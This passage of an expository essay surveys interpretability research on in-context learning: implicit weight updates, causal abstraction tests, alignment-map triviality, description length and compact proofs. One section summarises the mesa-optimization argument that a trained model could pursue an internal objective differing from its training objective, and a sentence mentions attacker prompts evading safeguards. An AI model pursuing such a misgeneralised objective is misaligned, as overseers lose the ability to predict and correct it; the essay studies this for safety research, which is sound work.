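| Wa | 3 | 1 |
| Wa′ | 7 | 2 |
| ΔW | (2, 2) | (0.5, −0.5) |

Adding (2, 2) to W gives the right value of 7 for the first query but leaves the second query's value at 1, the same as without context. A learned function has to work for every query, but the formula gives a different change to W for each one. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the theorem to every token position and to more realistic blocks, and each position still gets its own change.

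Dherin and colleagues say explicitly that the hardware never performs the altered computation. Their theorem also holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of a network before training, so it can't be used to distinguish a learner from a network that has learned nothing. They show that the changes produced by successive context tokens have the form of gradient descent steps, but add that any sequence of additive changes can be written this way, given a suitable loss for each step. The exact result therefore redescribes F and doesn't show that f_c is part of the mechanism.

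Some of their other results are more informative about particular networks. In a transformer trained on linear regression, the implied weight changes pointed in much the same direction as those from fine-tuning on the examples, which the algebra doesn't guarantee. They also looked for a single change that would work for all queries after a given context. In a one-layer model, a change fitted to up to 100 queries came close to reproducing the effect of the context on new ones. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) similarly replaces the exact change for each token with one that minimises the average error. A fixed change that works for new queries shows that f_c has a compact approximation. To show that the network uses such an approximation, a researcher would still have to find a corresponding quantity in its activations and intervene on it.

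Linear attention, a simplified form that omits the step making attention weights add up to one, comes closer. It adds up one term per context token to form a matrix, then multiplies that matrix by a vector for the query to get the context's contribution to the attention output. The matrix doesn't depend on the query, and its size doesn't grow with the context. But as with the slope in the number example, a network could produce the same outputs without ever forming the matrix.

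### Learning and mesa-optimization

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented within it. Training is an optimiser because it searches through possible weights. Mesa-optimization occurs when training produces a model that is itself an optimiser. Behaviour alone can't establish that a model is one. In one of the paper's examples, a person searched for a way to keep water in a bottle, and the resulting bottle cap does this very effectively without searching for anything itself.

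Most of the learners in this section don't fit the definition. The bandit player adapts by keeping a count and never compares strategies, and the matching network only finds earlier positions and averages what it reads there. Even a learner that gives the same answers as gradient descent may not search. For the number pairs, one gradient step comes to 0.2 × Σxᵢyᵢ, which a network can compute without representing a loss. A network that repeatedly revised an internal estimate to reduce an error it had computed would be a much better candidate. A model could also fit the definition without learning anything from its prompt, for example if it planned by searching for high-scoring moves in a game.

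Hubinger and colleagues worry that a model's internal objective could differ from the one used to train it. In their example, a system trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red might learn the objective of reaching red things, and the difference would show only in a maze with blue doors. Learning from context isn't evidence of an internal objective, so by itself it gives little support to this worry. Some people use "search" so broadly that any system that adapts quickly counts as a mesa-optimizer. Every generally capable model would then count as a mesa-optimizer by definition, and no experiment could make the hypothesis more or less likely.

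## What must a causally complete explanation of a learner include?

A researcher explaining a learner has to know when the explanation is finished. A list of every multiplication in the forward pass would leave nothing out, but it would only restate the weights and the input. Philosophers of biology and neuroscience have dealt with a similar problem, and one influential answer is that a complete explanation includes everything relevant to a stated question and nothing else.

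### Relevant details

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a widely used definition of a mechanism as a set of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for some phenomenon. The phenomenon therefore determines what belongs to the mechanism. *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's 2007 claim that good mechanistic explanations describe "all and only" the relevant components. Some critics took views like Craver's to imply that more detail always makes an explanation better, in which case every useful simplification would be a defect.

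Craver and Kaplan replied that only relevant details count, and they tied relevance to a contrast. *From mechanisms to mechanistic explanatory texts* (Kohar, 2018) quotes their definition, in which the complete mechanism for P rather than P′ consists of all and only the factors relevant to that difference. Suppose a model answers "vump" rather than "plerk" for "herring". The activations that carry the labels from the two fish lines are relevant, because changing them changes the answer. Whatever makes the model produce a label at all, instead of naming another animal, is relevant to a different contrast, so a complete explanation of why it answered "vump" rather than "plerk" can leave it out.

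Kohar objects that a phenomenon can be contrasted with endlessly many alternatives. A car doing 90 km/h could have been doing 88 or standing still, and on Craver and Kaplan's definition each contrast has its own mechanism, even when the parts are the same. Kohar would keep one mechanism for each broadly described phenomenon, judge completeness by how well a description covers that mechanism, and use contrasts only to answer particular questions. This suits a learner, because any context could have been replaced by any other, and nobody could explain every such difference separately. An explanation of the learner should describe the mechanism once, in enough detail to answer questions about any contrast within a stated range.

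The encyclopedia entry also reports Wesley Salmon's distinction between explaining something by its causal history and explaining it by its internal structure. A balloon expands because someone heated it, and also because the gas molecules inside now strike its walls harder. The model's processing of the context is part of a learned function's causal history, so an explanation of how the function works can omit it. That same processing is part of the learner's internal structure, so an explanation of the learner is incomplete without it. The learner's causal history is its training, which accounts for the values of the weights but isn't needed to explain how they work.

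A causally complete explanation of a learner must always include some internal detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Craver and Kaplan, defines a purely phenomenal model as one that describes a mechanism's inputs, outputs and modulating factors but not its relevant internal causes. "This transformer does least squares" is such a model if it means only that the transformer's answers match those of least squares.

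### Matching a network to an algorithm

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make a similar distinction for neural networks. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness, over a stated distribution of inputs, to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations layer by layer. But as with probing, a match doesn't show that the network uses the matched quantity. To test whether it does, a researcher has to change the quantity's value in the network.

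Causal abstraction is a formal framework for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. The researcher specifies a candidate algorithm and an alignment map, which assigns parts of the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm and changing the corresponding activations in the network have matching effects.

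The usual test is the interchange intervention, a form of activation patching. Suppose that, after the four labelled lines, the candidate algorithm first decides whether the query is a fish or a bird and then looks up the label. The researcher runs the model on "herring" and on "eagle", then copies the activations assigned to the fish-or-bird variable from the "eagle" run into the "herring" run. If the network implements this algorithm, its answer should change from "vump" to "plerk". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

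To explain a learned function, the researcher keeps the context fixed. Write F(c, x; V ← x′) for the network's answer to the query x when the activations assigned to the variable V take the values they have for the query x′, and use the same notation for the algorithm G. The condition is

F(c, x; V ← x′) = G(x; V ← x′)

for every variable V and every pair of queries in a stated range. (The full definition also covers swaps of several variables at once.)

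For a learner, the algorithm takes the context as an input too, and the swapped values can come from a different context c′:

F(c, x; V ← (c′, x′)) = G(c, x; V ← (c′, x′))

for every variable, every pair of contexts in the task family and every pair of queries. The alignment map has to stay the same throughout. A researcher who chose a new map for each context would have explained many learned functions without explaining the learner. When c′ = c and x′ = x, the swap changes nothing, so the condition also requires the algorithm to give the network's ordinary answers.

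If the learner has a task state, the explanation's variables must include the quantities from which the network builds it. Copying a whole task state from one context to another tests only how the network uses that state. Gibson and colleagues made this swap in their memorising network, but the swap alone wouldn't have shown that the state was an average over pairs of neighbouring symbols. A researcher can test that by altering one quantity, such as the record of a single pair, and checking that the task state and the answer both change as the algorithm predicts. If the learner instead compares the query directly with the examples, the variables would be the similarities and the weighted labels.

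Even a perfect score on all these swaps doesn't establish completeness, because an alignment map can leave part of the network unassigned. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) argues that leaving components out of an explanation requires a causal justification. To test an explanation of a learner, a researcher could replace the unassigned activations with ones from runs on other contexts and check that the answer stays the same. If the answer changes, the explanation has left out something that affects it.

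### Changing one number in the regression example

In the earlier regression example, least squares and the fixed gradient step agreed on context A, where Σxᵢyᵢ is 10 and Σxᵢ² is 5, but disagreed on context B, where the sums are 20 and 10. Suppose a researcher finds the activations that hold each sum, runs the network on context A, and replaces one or both sums with their values from context B.

| Change to the run on context A | Least-squares slope | Gradient-step slope |
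|---|---|---|
| None | 10 / 5 = 2 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |
| Σxᵢ² from context B | 10 / 10 = 1 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |
| Σxᵢyᵢ from context B | 20 / 5 = 4 | 0.2 × 20 = 4 |
| Both sums from context B | 20 / 10 = 2 | 0.2 × 20 = 4 |

Replacing Σxᵢ² = 5 with 10 separates two learners that agree on context A. For the query 3, least squares then predicts 3, while the gradient step still predicts 6. Replacing only Σxᵢyᵢ doesn't separate them, because it changes both predictions by the same amount. A researcher who tested only that variable could therefore report a perfect score for either algorithm.

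A slope of 1 after the first swap would be good evidence that the network divides by the sum of squared inputs. An unchanged slope would be weaker evidence for the gradient step, because the network might hold a second copy of the sum elsewhere.

Interventions can also mislead by putting a network into a state it never enters by itself. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over whether some interventions activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. In this example, the researcher can check for this by using the pairs (1, 1) and (3, 3), which make both sums equal to 10 without any intervention. A network that does least squares should find a slope of 1 for that context.

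### When any algorithm fits

So far the researcher has known where the network holds each sum. In practice, researchers usually train an alignment map to find this out, and the result depends on the kinds of map they allow. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds. The simplest assigns individual neurons to variables. A linear map first rotates or reflects the space of activations, so that a variable can correspond to a direction spread over many neurons. A non-linear map can also bend that space, as long as the process is reversible, and the paper uses a second neural network for this.

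They prove that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task passes all interchange interventions on every network that solves the task. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
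- The network's neurons can be grouped to match the order in which the algorithm computes its variables.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable. They show that the second almost surely holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding, and they acknowledge that the third can fail in theory.

The second and third assumptions indicate why the result is possible. If the activations at a layer identify the input, a sufficiently complicated map can compute the value the algorithm's variable would have for that input, and the value will then appear to have been stored by the network. After a swap, the map has to convert the altered variables back into activations, and some setting of the activations will produce whatever answer the algorithm requires. The map can therefore carry out the algorithm itself, regardless of what the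 network computes.

The last assumption limits what the theorem means for learners. Least squares can't match a network that gives a slope of 4 on context B, since their ordinary answers differ. But interchange tests may fail to distinguish learners that give the same answers throughout the task family, such as the earlier pair of regression networks, only one of which computes the slope. If both read and write their numbers as text, and the other assumptions hold, a network of either kind would pass every interchange test for both algorithms.

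Experiments by Sutter and colleagues show that powerful maps can succeed even when the network doesn't solve the task. In one task, a small network received four vectors and had to decide whether "are the first two equal?" and "are the last two equal?" had the same answer. They tested whether the network implements an algorithm that checks the two equalities separately and then compares the results. With linear maps, the algorithm's score fell substantially in the third layer. With non-linear maps, the score was nearly perfect in every layer, so the drop doesn't by itself show that the network stops representing the separate equalities there. A non-linear map reached more than 80% even on a network with random weights.

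A different algorithm, which keeps a copy of the first vector until the final step, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Further tests suggested that the non-linear map was too small to find the match. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but training may not find it.

The other main experiment used indirect object identification, the two-name task that Franco and colleagues also studied. The algorithm's one internal variable recorded the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps scored 100% on models with random weights, whatever their size. They could also align the algorithm, less accurately, with the two smallest trained models, neither of which had learned the task. The largest model began to solve the task at about training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored close to 100% from the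 start of training. The linear map's score followed the model's own accuracy much more closely.

A random network is easy to reject because its ordinary answers are wrong, but a trained network that answers correctly can't be ruled out this way. Allowing only linear maps avoids the triviality, but it assumes that networks encode variables linearly, and there is evidence that they sometimes don't. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy, and they recommend deciding case by case.

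### Many explanations of one small network

Restricting the map doesn't guarantee a single explanation either. Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough that they could list and test huge numbers of candidate explanations. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computed exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations, including "either, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They counted two explanations as incompatible if the explanations proposed different algorithms for the behaviour or placed the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

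One search started from circuits and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations as logic gates, for a total of 45,543. The other search started from only two algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

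As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. Preferring simpler or sparser explanations didn't narrow them down to one. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and the small final section of that network contained 3,209 valid circuits.

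Some of this variety may be harmless. If a network holds the same variable in two places, a researcher could treat the two mappings as parts of one redundant mechanism. Two different algorithms that both pass are harder to reconcile. All the networks were multilayer perceptrons trained on simple tasks, so transformers trained on text might behave differently. Méloux and colleagues accept this, but reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

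### What more contexts can settle

XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, so the tests could not be made much more demanding. A learner's task family leaves much more room for demanding tests. If an explanation must pass every test, adding contexts can rule out explanations but never add any, because an explanation that passes on a wide family also passes on any part of it.

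Two networks can both do least squares but compute it from different quantities. One divides the sum Σxᵢyᵢ by the sum Σxᵢ², and the other divides the average of xᵢyᵢ by the average of xᵢ². The number of examples cancels out, so the networks give the same answers for every context and query. If every context has two examples, interchange interventions can't distinguish the networks either, because each average is always half the corresponding sum.

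We can distinguish the two networks by copying the quantity for squared inputs from a four-example context, with inputs 1, 1, 2 and 2, into a run on context A. In the first network, this quantity is a sum of 10, so the slope becomes 10 / 10 = 1. In the second, it is an average of 2.5, so the slope stays at 5 / 2.5 = 2. This difference appears only when the context length varies, so no number of two-example contexts could reveal it.

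Variety also helps expose maps that have memorised their training cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map for indirect object identification on sentences with one set of names and tested it with another, its accuracy was low. The equivalent check for a learner would be to train the map on some contexts and test it on others with unfamiliar labels, rules or lengths. Failure wouldn't prove the algorithm wrong, since a better map might exist, but success would be much harder to attribute to memorisation. Williams and colleagues also recommend studying unusual cases and patterns of breakdown, because these can be characteristic of a specific algorithm.

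Méloux and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that requiring a network to do more leaves fewer explanations to choose from. When they trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, with no significant change after that. They tested this because a network with more to do might use its activations more efficiently, with fewer involved in each task. However, these networks computed all the gates in parallel, with a separate output for each, whereas a learner uses the context to determine which task to do.

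Adding more contexts can't eliminate the problem. The triviality theorem holds for any countable task family, so if the alignment map is unrestricted, the theorem still covers learners that agree on every context. A researcher can also test only some of the contexts in a large family.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the system. Physicists accept something similar in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. The pragmatic standard seems reasonable for contexts like those already tested. But safety researchers also want to know what a model will do with unfamiliar contexts, where explanations that passed the same tests may make different predictions.

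### Where does the task family end?

An explanation can be complete for one task family and incomplete for a larger one. In their experiments on linear functions, Garg and colleagues defined the family by choosing how to generate the weights and inputs. Their transformer did so badly on tripled inputs that least squares could be a complete explanation only for a family that excludes such inputs.

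A language model comes with no such definition of the family of prompts an explanation must cover. The animal prompt belongs to the family of lists with two invented labels, but also to the broader families of lists with any labels and of all prompts that teach a classification by example. An explanation that is complete for invented labels could omit the effect of a label's ordinary meaning, which matters when the labels are "positive" and "negative". If the family contained every possible prompt, a complete explanation would have to cover almost everything the model does. Researchers also haven't agreed on the phenomenon to be explained, so they can't use it to set the boundary of the mechanism.

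Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness over a particular distribution of inputs, which at least makes the choice of distribution explicit. For a learner, the distribution would have to cover contexts as well as queries. But an average can hide serious failures. If 1% of contexts are of an unusual kind, an explanation could fail on all of them and still score 99%. Those contexts might include the prompts that attackers write to get around a model's safeguards.

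Requiring success on every context would avoid this, but it would make it even more important to specify which contexts belong to the family. Kohar proposes defining a class of contrasts by a condition for membership, and the same could work for contexts. For example, a researcher could specify lists of four to forty lines, where each line pairs a common animal with one of two invented labels, and test an explanation on a random sample of these lists. Researchers have not agreed on a comparable condition for in-context learning in general, and a model's training is little help in choosing one, because nobody divided the text into tasks.

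## Can one account of a learner be shorter than accounts of everything it learns?

A full record of a model's activations and answers over a task family would leave nothing out, but nobody could read it or use it to predict what the model does on tasks outside the family. Researchers therefore want much shorter explanations.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression. On this view, someone understands a series of observations if they have a shorter description from which they could reproduce the observations or predict new ones. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace an endless table of a pendulum's positions. Pure noise has no regularities, so no shorter description can reproduce it.

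A short description isn't necessarily an explanation. A zip file can reproduce a document exactly from fewer bits, but reading those bits doesn't help anyone understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that explanations are the compressions that help people understand.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes three measures of an explanation's shortness: the number of entities it mentions, the number of bits needed to write it down, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. Counting entities is the least reliable, since an attention head and a whole layer would each count as one. The number of bits, or description length, is easier to apply to learners, though it depends on what the reader already knows.

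The same paper defines a quantity called co-explanation, which measures how much an explanation connects separate observations:

log₂ [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E)) ],

where E is the explanation and the xᵢ are the observations. Suppose E is that the model gives one invented label to fish and the other to birds, with both assignments equally likely. Each of four answers then has a probability of 1/2 by itself, and multiplying these gives 1/16. Together the answers have a probability of 1/2, because the first settles the other three. The ratio is 8, so the explanation scores 3 bits. An explanation that treats the answers as unrelated coin flips scores zero.

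### Short code and long weights

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. The code specifies the architecture, the objective and the learning rule, and researchers understand it well enough to teach it and change it. But the trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can explain in comparable detail how it distinguishes cats from dogs.

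Lillicrap and Kording argue that a trained network is hard to describe briefly because the world it learns about is complicated. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. No such list is known for Go, and however many rules a player has learned, the remaining ones still matter a great deal. Recognising objects also takes a lot of detailed knowledge. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them, but no general principle implies either fact, so a network has to learn such facts from its data and store them. Lillicrap and Kording report that networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, could not readily be compressed below about 100,000 parameters, and that people could not make sense of the compressed versions either.

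The comparison between code and weights leaves out the training data, without which the code doesn't determine the weights. Lillicrap and Kording accept this and divide a trained system into principles that people can communicate and data that they can't. The principles explain the network's causal history, but knowing that history may not be enough to understand the network. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) considers artificial networks for which researchers know every connection, every neuron's behaviour, the learning rule and the whole training history, and still asks what it would mean to understand them.

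Lillicrap and Kording also allow that researchers may eventually find a compact description of trained networks. As a demanding test, they suggest asking whether programmers could use the description to write a powerful network directly, without training.

### When the learning rule is in the weights

With in-context learning, the rule by which the model learns from a prompt is stored in the weights, which Lillicrap and Kording think we can't describe briefly. We can't infer the length of this rule from the length of the training code, because Gibson and colleagues got both a memorising network and a matching one from the same kind of training.

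However, Lillicrap and Kording's pessimism is about facts a network has absorbed from the world, and a learning procedure may need few of those. A few lines of code can generate the linear functions on which Garg and colleagues trained their transformer. Least squares, which the model nearly matches on inputs like those in its training, can be written in one line. If the network computes something similar, most of what its 9.5 million weights do can be described briefly, although a mechanistic account would also have to include where in the network each step happens.

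Language models are harder to describe because their learning draws on what they already know, such as which animals are fish, and this is the same kind of knowledge as the facts about balloons. We could keep the explanation short by treating this knowledge as a library and describing only how the learner uses it, but that would work only if the network separates the learning procedure from the knowledge. We can't tell from Lillicrap and Kording's argument whether it does.

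### A two-part measure

Suppose we want to explain the functions that a model learns from n different contexts. We could explain each function separately, or we could explain the learner once and add the task state for each context. The second option has a total length of

L(learner) + L(s₁) + L(s₂) + … + L(sₙ),

where L is description length in bits and sᵢ is the task state for context i.

In an invented example, the learner takes 2,000 bits to describe and each task state takes 50, while each function described alone takes 300. For n functions, the two accounts are equally long when 2,000 + 50n = 300n, which gives n = 8.

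| Contexts | Learner plus task states | Functions described alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,050 bits | 300 bits |
| 8 | 2,400 bits | 2,400 bits |
| 100 | 7,000 bits | 30,000 bits |

For a single task, an explanation of the learner is longer than an explanation of the function it learns. Beyond eight tasks, explaining the learner saves 250 bits for each additional task. The comparison is fair only if both explanations are equally accurate and include the same amount of internal detail. Anyone with a complete description of the learner and the context could work out the state, so the 50 bits that describe it save the reader a calculation.

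Real descriptions of neural networks are much longer. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) applies a two-part code to sparse autoencoders, networks trained to represent a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. The sender transmits the decoder, which contains the dictionary, once, and then transmits which features are active for each token and how strongly.

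For one layer of GPT-2, about 65 of 25,000 features are active at a time. Encoding each active feature takes about 14.6 bits to identify it and 7 bits to record its strength, for a total of 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly at 7 bits each would take 5,376 bits. The shorter code accounts for 93% of the variance in the activations, so it loses some information.

The figure of 1,405 bits doesn't include the decoder, whose share of the total shrinks as the number of tokens grows. The decoder's dictionary has 25,000 × 768 numbers, which take about 134 million bits at 7 bits each. At a saving of 3,971 bits per token, it takes about 34,000 tokens to offset the dictionary's length. A language model's learner might likewise take many bits to describe and still shorten the total description if it handles enough tasks.

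Ayonrinde and colleagues also address part of the zip-file problem by requiring that people can understand each feature separately and then add the explanations together. With 25,000 features there are more than 300 million pairs, so nobody could keep track of how every feature changes the meaning of every other. A task state would be easier to understand if it met the same condition, for instance if one part recorded the relevant category and another recorded the labels.

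### Where the saving disappears

A task state can't be shorter than the information it must contain. If a task family contains N equally likely functions, identifying one takes at least log₂ N bits on average. For example, if a context randomly assigns one of two labels to each of 100 animals, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments, so the state needs 100 bits however good the learner is. If a prompt spells out a long program, the state may have to be as long as the program. For a learner that compares the query directly with the examples, the closest thing to a task state may be the list of examples.

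A learner's description can also become too long. In a footnote, Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that models may have memorised some answers or rely on "bags of faulty heuristics". Describing such a model requires describing each special case. In the invented example, if every new task added 250 bits to the learner's description, there would be no saving, and the description would never become as short as the separate accounts of what it learns.

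Gibson and colleagues' two networks illustrate both problems. Suppose we record each transition probability to 8 bits, so that a chain's 90 independent probabilities take 720 bits. Describing the memorising network trained on 94 chains takes 94 × 720 = 67,680 bits for the stored chains alone. After a long sequence, about 7 more bits identify the chain the network has settled on. The description of the matching network includes no stored chains, but stating what it has learned from one long sequence takes up to 720 bits. Neither network gives us a much shorter description of the chains themselves, because random chains have little in common apart from their form. Explaining the learner does save us from describing the same attention heads and layers again for every chain.

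The shortest description can lie between one with a few general parts and one with many specialized parts. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on images of handwritten digits and compared versions that were equally accurate. In the version with the shortest description, the features looked like pen strokes, which several digits can share. In versions with more features in total but fewer active for each image, the features looked like whole digits from the dataset. Those versions resemble a learner that stores complete tasks.

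### Measuring an explanation by the length of a proof

To use description length in practice, researchers need to check that a short explanation is accurate. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) checks explanations by turning them into proofs that a model reaches at least a certain accuracy. A good explanation should make such a proof possible without running the model on every input.

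Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layers, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. They paid more attention to larger numbers and copied whatever they attended to. Increasing a number by one multiplied the attention it received by about 3.4.

The proofs use a program that computes an accuracy figure from a model's weights. A general theorem establishes that this figure is never higher than the model's true accuracy, and the rest of each proof is the record of running the program on a particular model. Gross and colleagues estimated a proof's length by counting the arithmetic operations in that run.

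| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic proof | 2²⁵ | 0.9531 |
| Sub-cubic proof | 2²¹ | 0.702 |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than the exhaustive one. It separately analyzes the attention head's choice of number, the head's copying of that number, and the direct path that bypasses the head. It also proves that the model must get a sequence right if it gets certain simpler sequences right, each with at most three different numbers, so the number of cases to check grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power.

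The sub-cubic proof is another 16 times shorter because it uses more of the explanation, including the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. But wherever the explanation is incomplete, the proof has to assume the worst case, which lowers the accuracy it can guarantee.

We can treat the first three numbers as a context and the last as a query. The function for each context is then f_c(x) = max(m, x), where m is the largest number in the context. This isn't learning in Zhao's sense, since the model doesn't infer a hidden rule. Still, there are 64³ = 262,144 contexts, and one proof covering all of them is far shorter than a separate check of each one.

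Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of the same length, guarantees tended to be stronger for models that fitted the explanation more closely. This supports using proofs to grade explanations, but the strength of a guarantee also depends on the mathematical techniques used in the proof. One trick for bounding sums raised the sub-cubic proof's guarantee from 0.349 to 0.702 without using any new information about the models.

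The main obstacle was noise. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of the model's matrices separately, each error was small, but the proof had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way, so it could no longer guarantee anything useful. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in real networks. If so, an accurate explanation of a large model might not lead to a short proof.

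Two teams had published incompatible explanations of networks trained on group operations, which are abstract versions of operations such as adding or rotating. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) extends the method to this disagreement. It proposes a more complete explanation and compares it with the earlier ones by turning the explanations into proofs. The new explanation gave shorter proofs and stronger guarantees. Comparing proofs is therefore a practical way to choose between rival explanations, which interchange interventions alone may fail to do.

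Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, tackled MLP layers, which the models that found the largest number did not have. Their models added two numbers a and b modulo 59, so that the answer starts again from 0 after 58. Earlier researchers had described what the MLP layer does by running it on every possible input. Yip and colleagues found that its neurons approximate an integral:

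∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π, c is a candidate answer, k is one of a few frequencies and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each neuron contributes something like one rectangle to an estimate of the area under a curve, so a single formula describes hundreds of neurons. Yip and colleagues used it to bound the layer's error in an amount of time proportional to its number of parameters, without trying every pair of inputs.

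People still had to write all these proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to construct them from a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features for several layers. In experiments on small language models that write children's stories, the bounds were informative within a single MLP layer, but the errors for a whole model were too large for the proof to guarantee anything. Error arises partly because several features affect the same neuron. Training the crosscoder to concentrate each neuron's input in one feature raised the largest feature's average share of that input from 30% to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy.

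These methods measure the work needed to verify an explanation, which can differ greatly from the explanation's length. "The model outputs the largest number" is a short description, but checking it by brute force takes 2⁴⁷ operations.

### Counting the parts and the wiring

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose measuring description length directly and seeking the shortest explanation that stays faithful to the model within a chosen tolerance. Each part of the explanation must be detailed enough to reconstruct what the corresponding part of the model does, so a label such as "a mathematical function" wouldn't qualify.

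They divide the length into two quantities. Representation complexity is the length needed to describe a model's parts and how they are connected. Interpretation complexity is the length needed to relate those parts to concepts people understand. In the zip-file example, representation complexity is low and interpretation complexity is very high.

One worked example is a small linear classifier that takes 64 inputs and identifies an animal and its colour. Each parameter adds 8 bits to the account, and each part or connection adds 16. As a single block, the classifier has 256 parameters and three parts or connections, for a total of 2,096 bits. Splitting it into parts that share some information reduces the total to 1,824 bits. Cutting a connection that lets information about the animal into the colour calculation reduces it to 1,744 bits and makes the two calculations easier to understand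 separately.

Breaking a model into simpler parts doesn't always help, because every new part and connection adds to the diagram. The parts may also be harder to interpret. Gauderis and colleagues therefore count a new breakdown as an improvement only if it lowers representation complexity by at least as much as it raises interpretation complexity.

For a learner, this rule would favour finding a part that the network reuses across contexts and describing it once. Representation complexity is easy to calculate, but interpretation complexity is not, because it depends on who is reading and what they already know. Gauderis and colleagues suggest choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures people usually find easier to interpret, such as sparse ones. If that choice is right, shortening the representation can't make the interpretation harder. They report no experiments, so whether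 this would work for a trained transformer is unknown.

### Short rules with long consequences

Even a complete description of a learner may leave some of its behaviour unexplained. If the gradient-step learner from the earlier regression example keeps taking steps of size 0.2 on context B, the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 6), its slope starts at 0 and alternates between 0 and 4, never settling on the correct value of 2. Explaining this oscillation takes some extra algebra. Each step multiplies the error in the slope by 1 − 0.2 × Σxᵢ². For context B, Σxᵢ² is 10, so the factor is −1 and the error changes sign at every step without shrinking.

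The extra explanation is short here, but it can be longer than the rules themselves. In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, gives an example from Conway's Game of Life. The game is played on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. ARC estimates that these rules take about 200 bits to write down. But the only explanation for some correlation between cells might be the behaviour of a particular pattern of 250 cells. Specifying an arbitrary pattern of that size takes 250 bits, and the pattern could be any size.

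The Game of Life shows that an explanation can be larger than the model it explains. This matters to ARC because it hopes to find explanations automatically during training. If explanations were always smaller than models, searching for an explanation during training would take no more compute than searching for the weights.

ARC replies that a long explanation may still take little computation to find. A glider is a small pattern that moves across the grid. Gliders can cause a strong correlation only if they appear often, which in a random grid requires the grid to be large enough. Simulating such a grid takes a lot of computation, and someone who used as much computation to search random patterns would find gliders about as quickly as the simulation produces them. ARC therefore conjectures that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model. It calls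 this plausible and says that it has found neither a clear counterexample nor a strong argument that the conjecture always holds.

The conjecture concerns how hard it is to find an explanation. ARC doesn't require the explanation to be one that people can understand, and it considers one with 175 billion parameters, as many as GPT-3. Such an explanation might let another program detect when a model's behaviour has an unusual cause, but it wouldn't give a researcher a short account of a learner.

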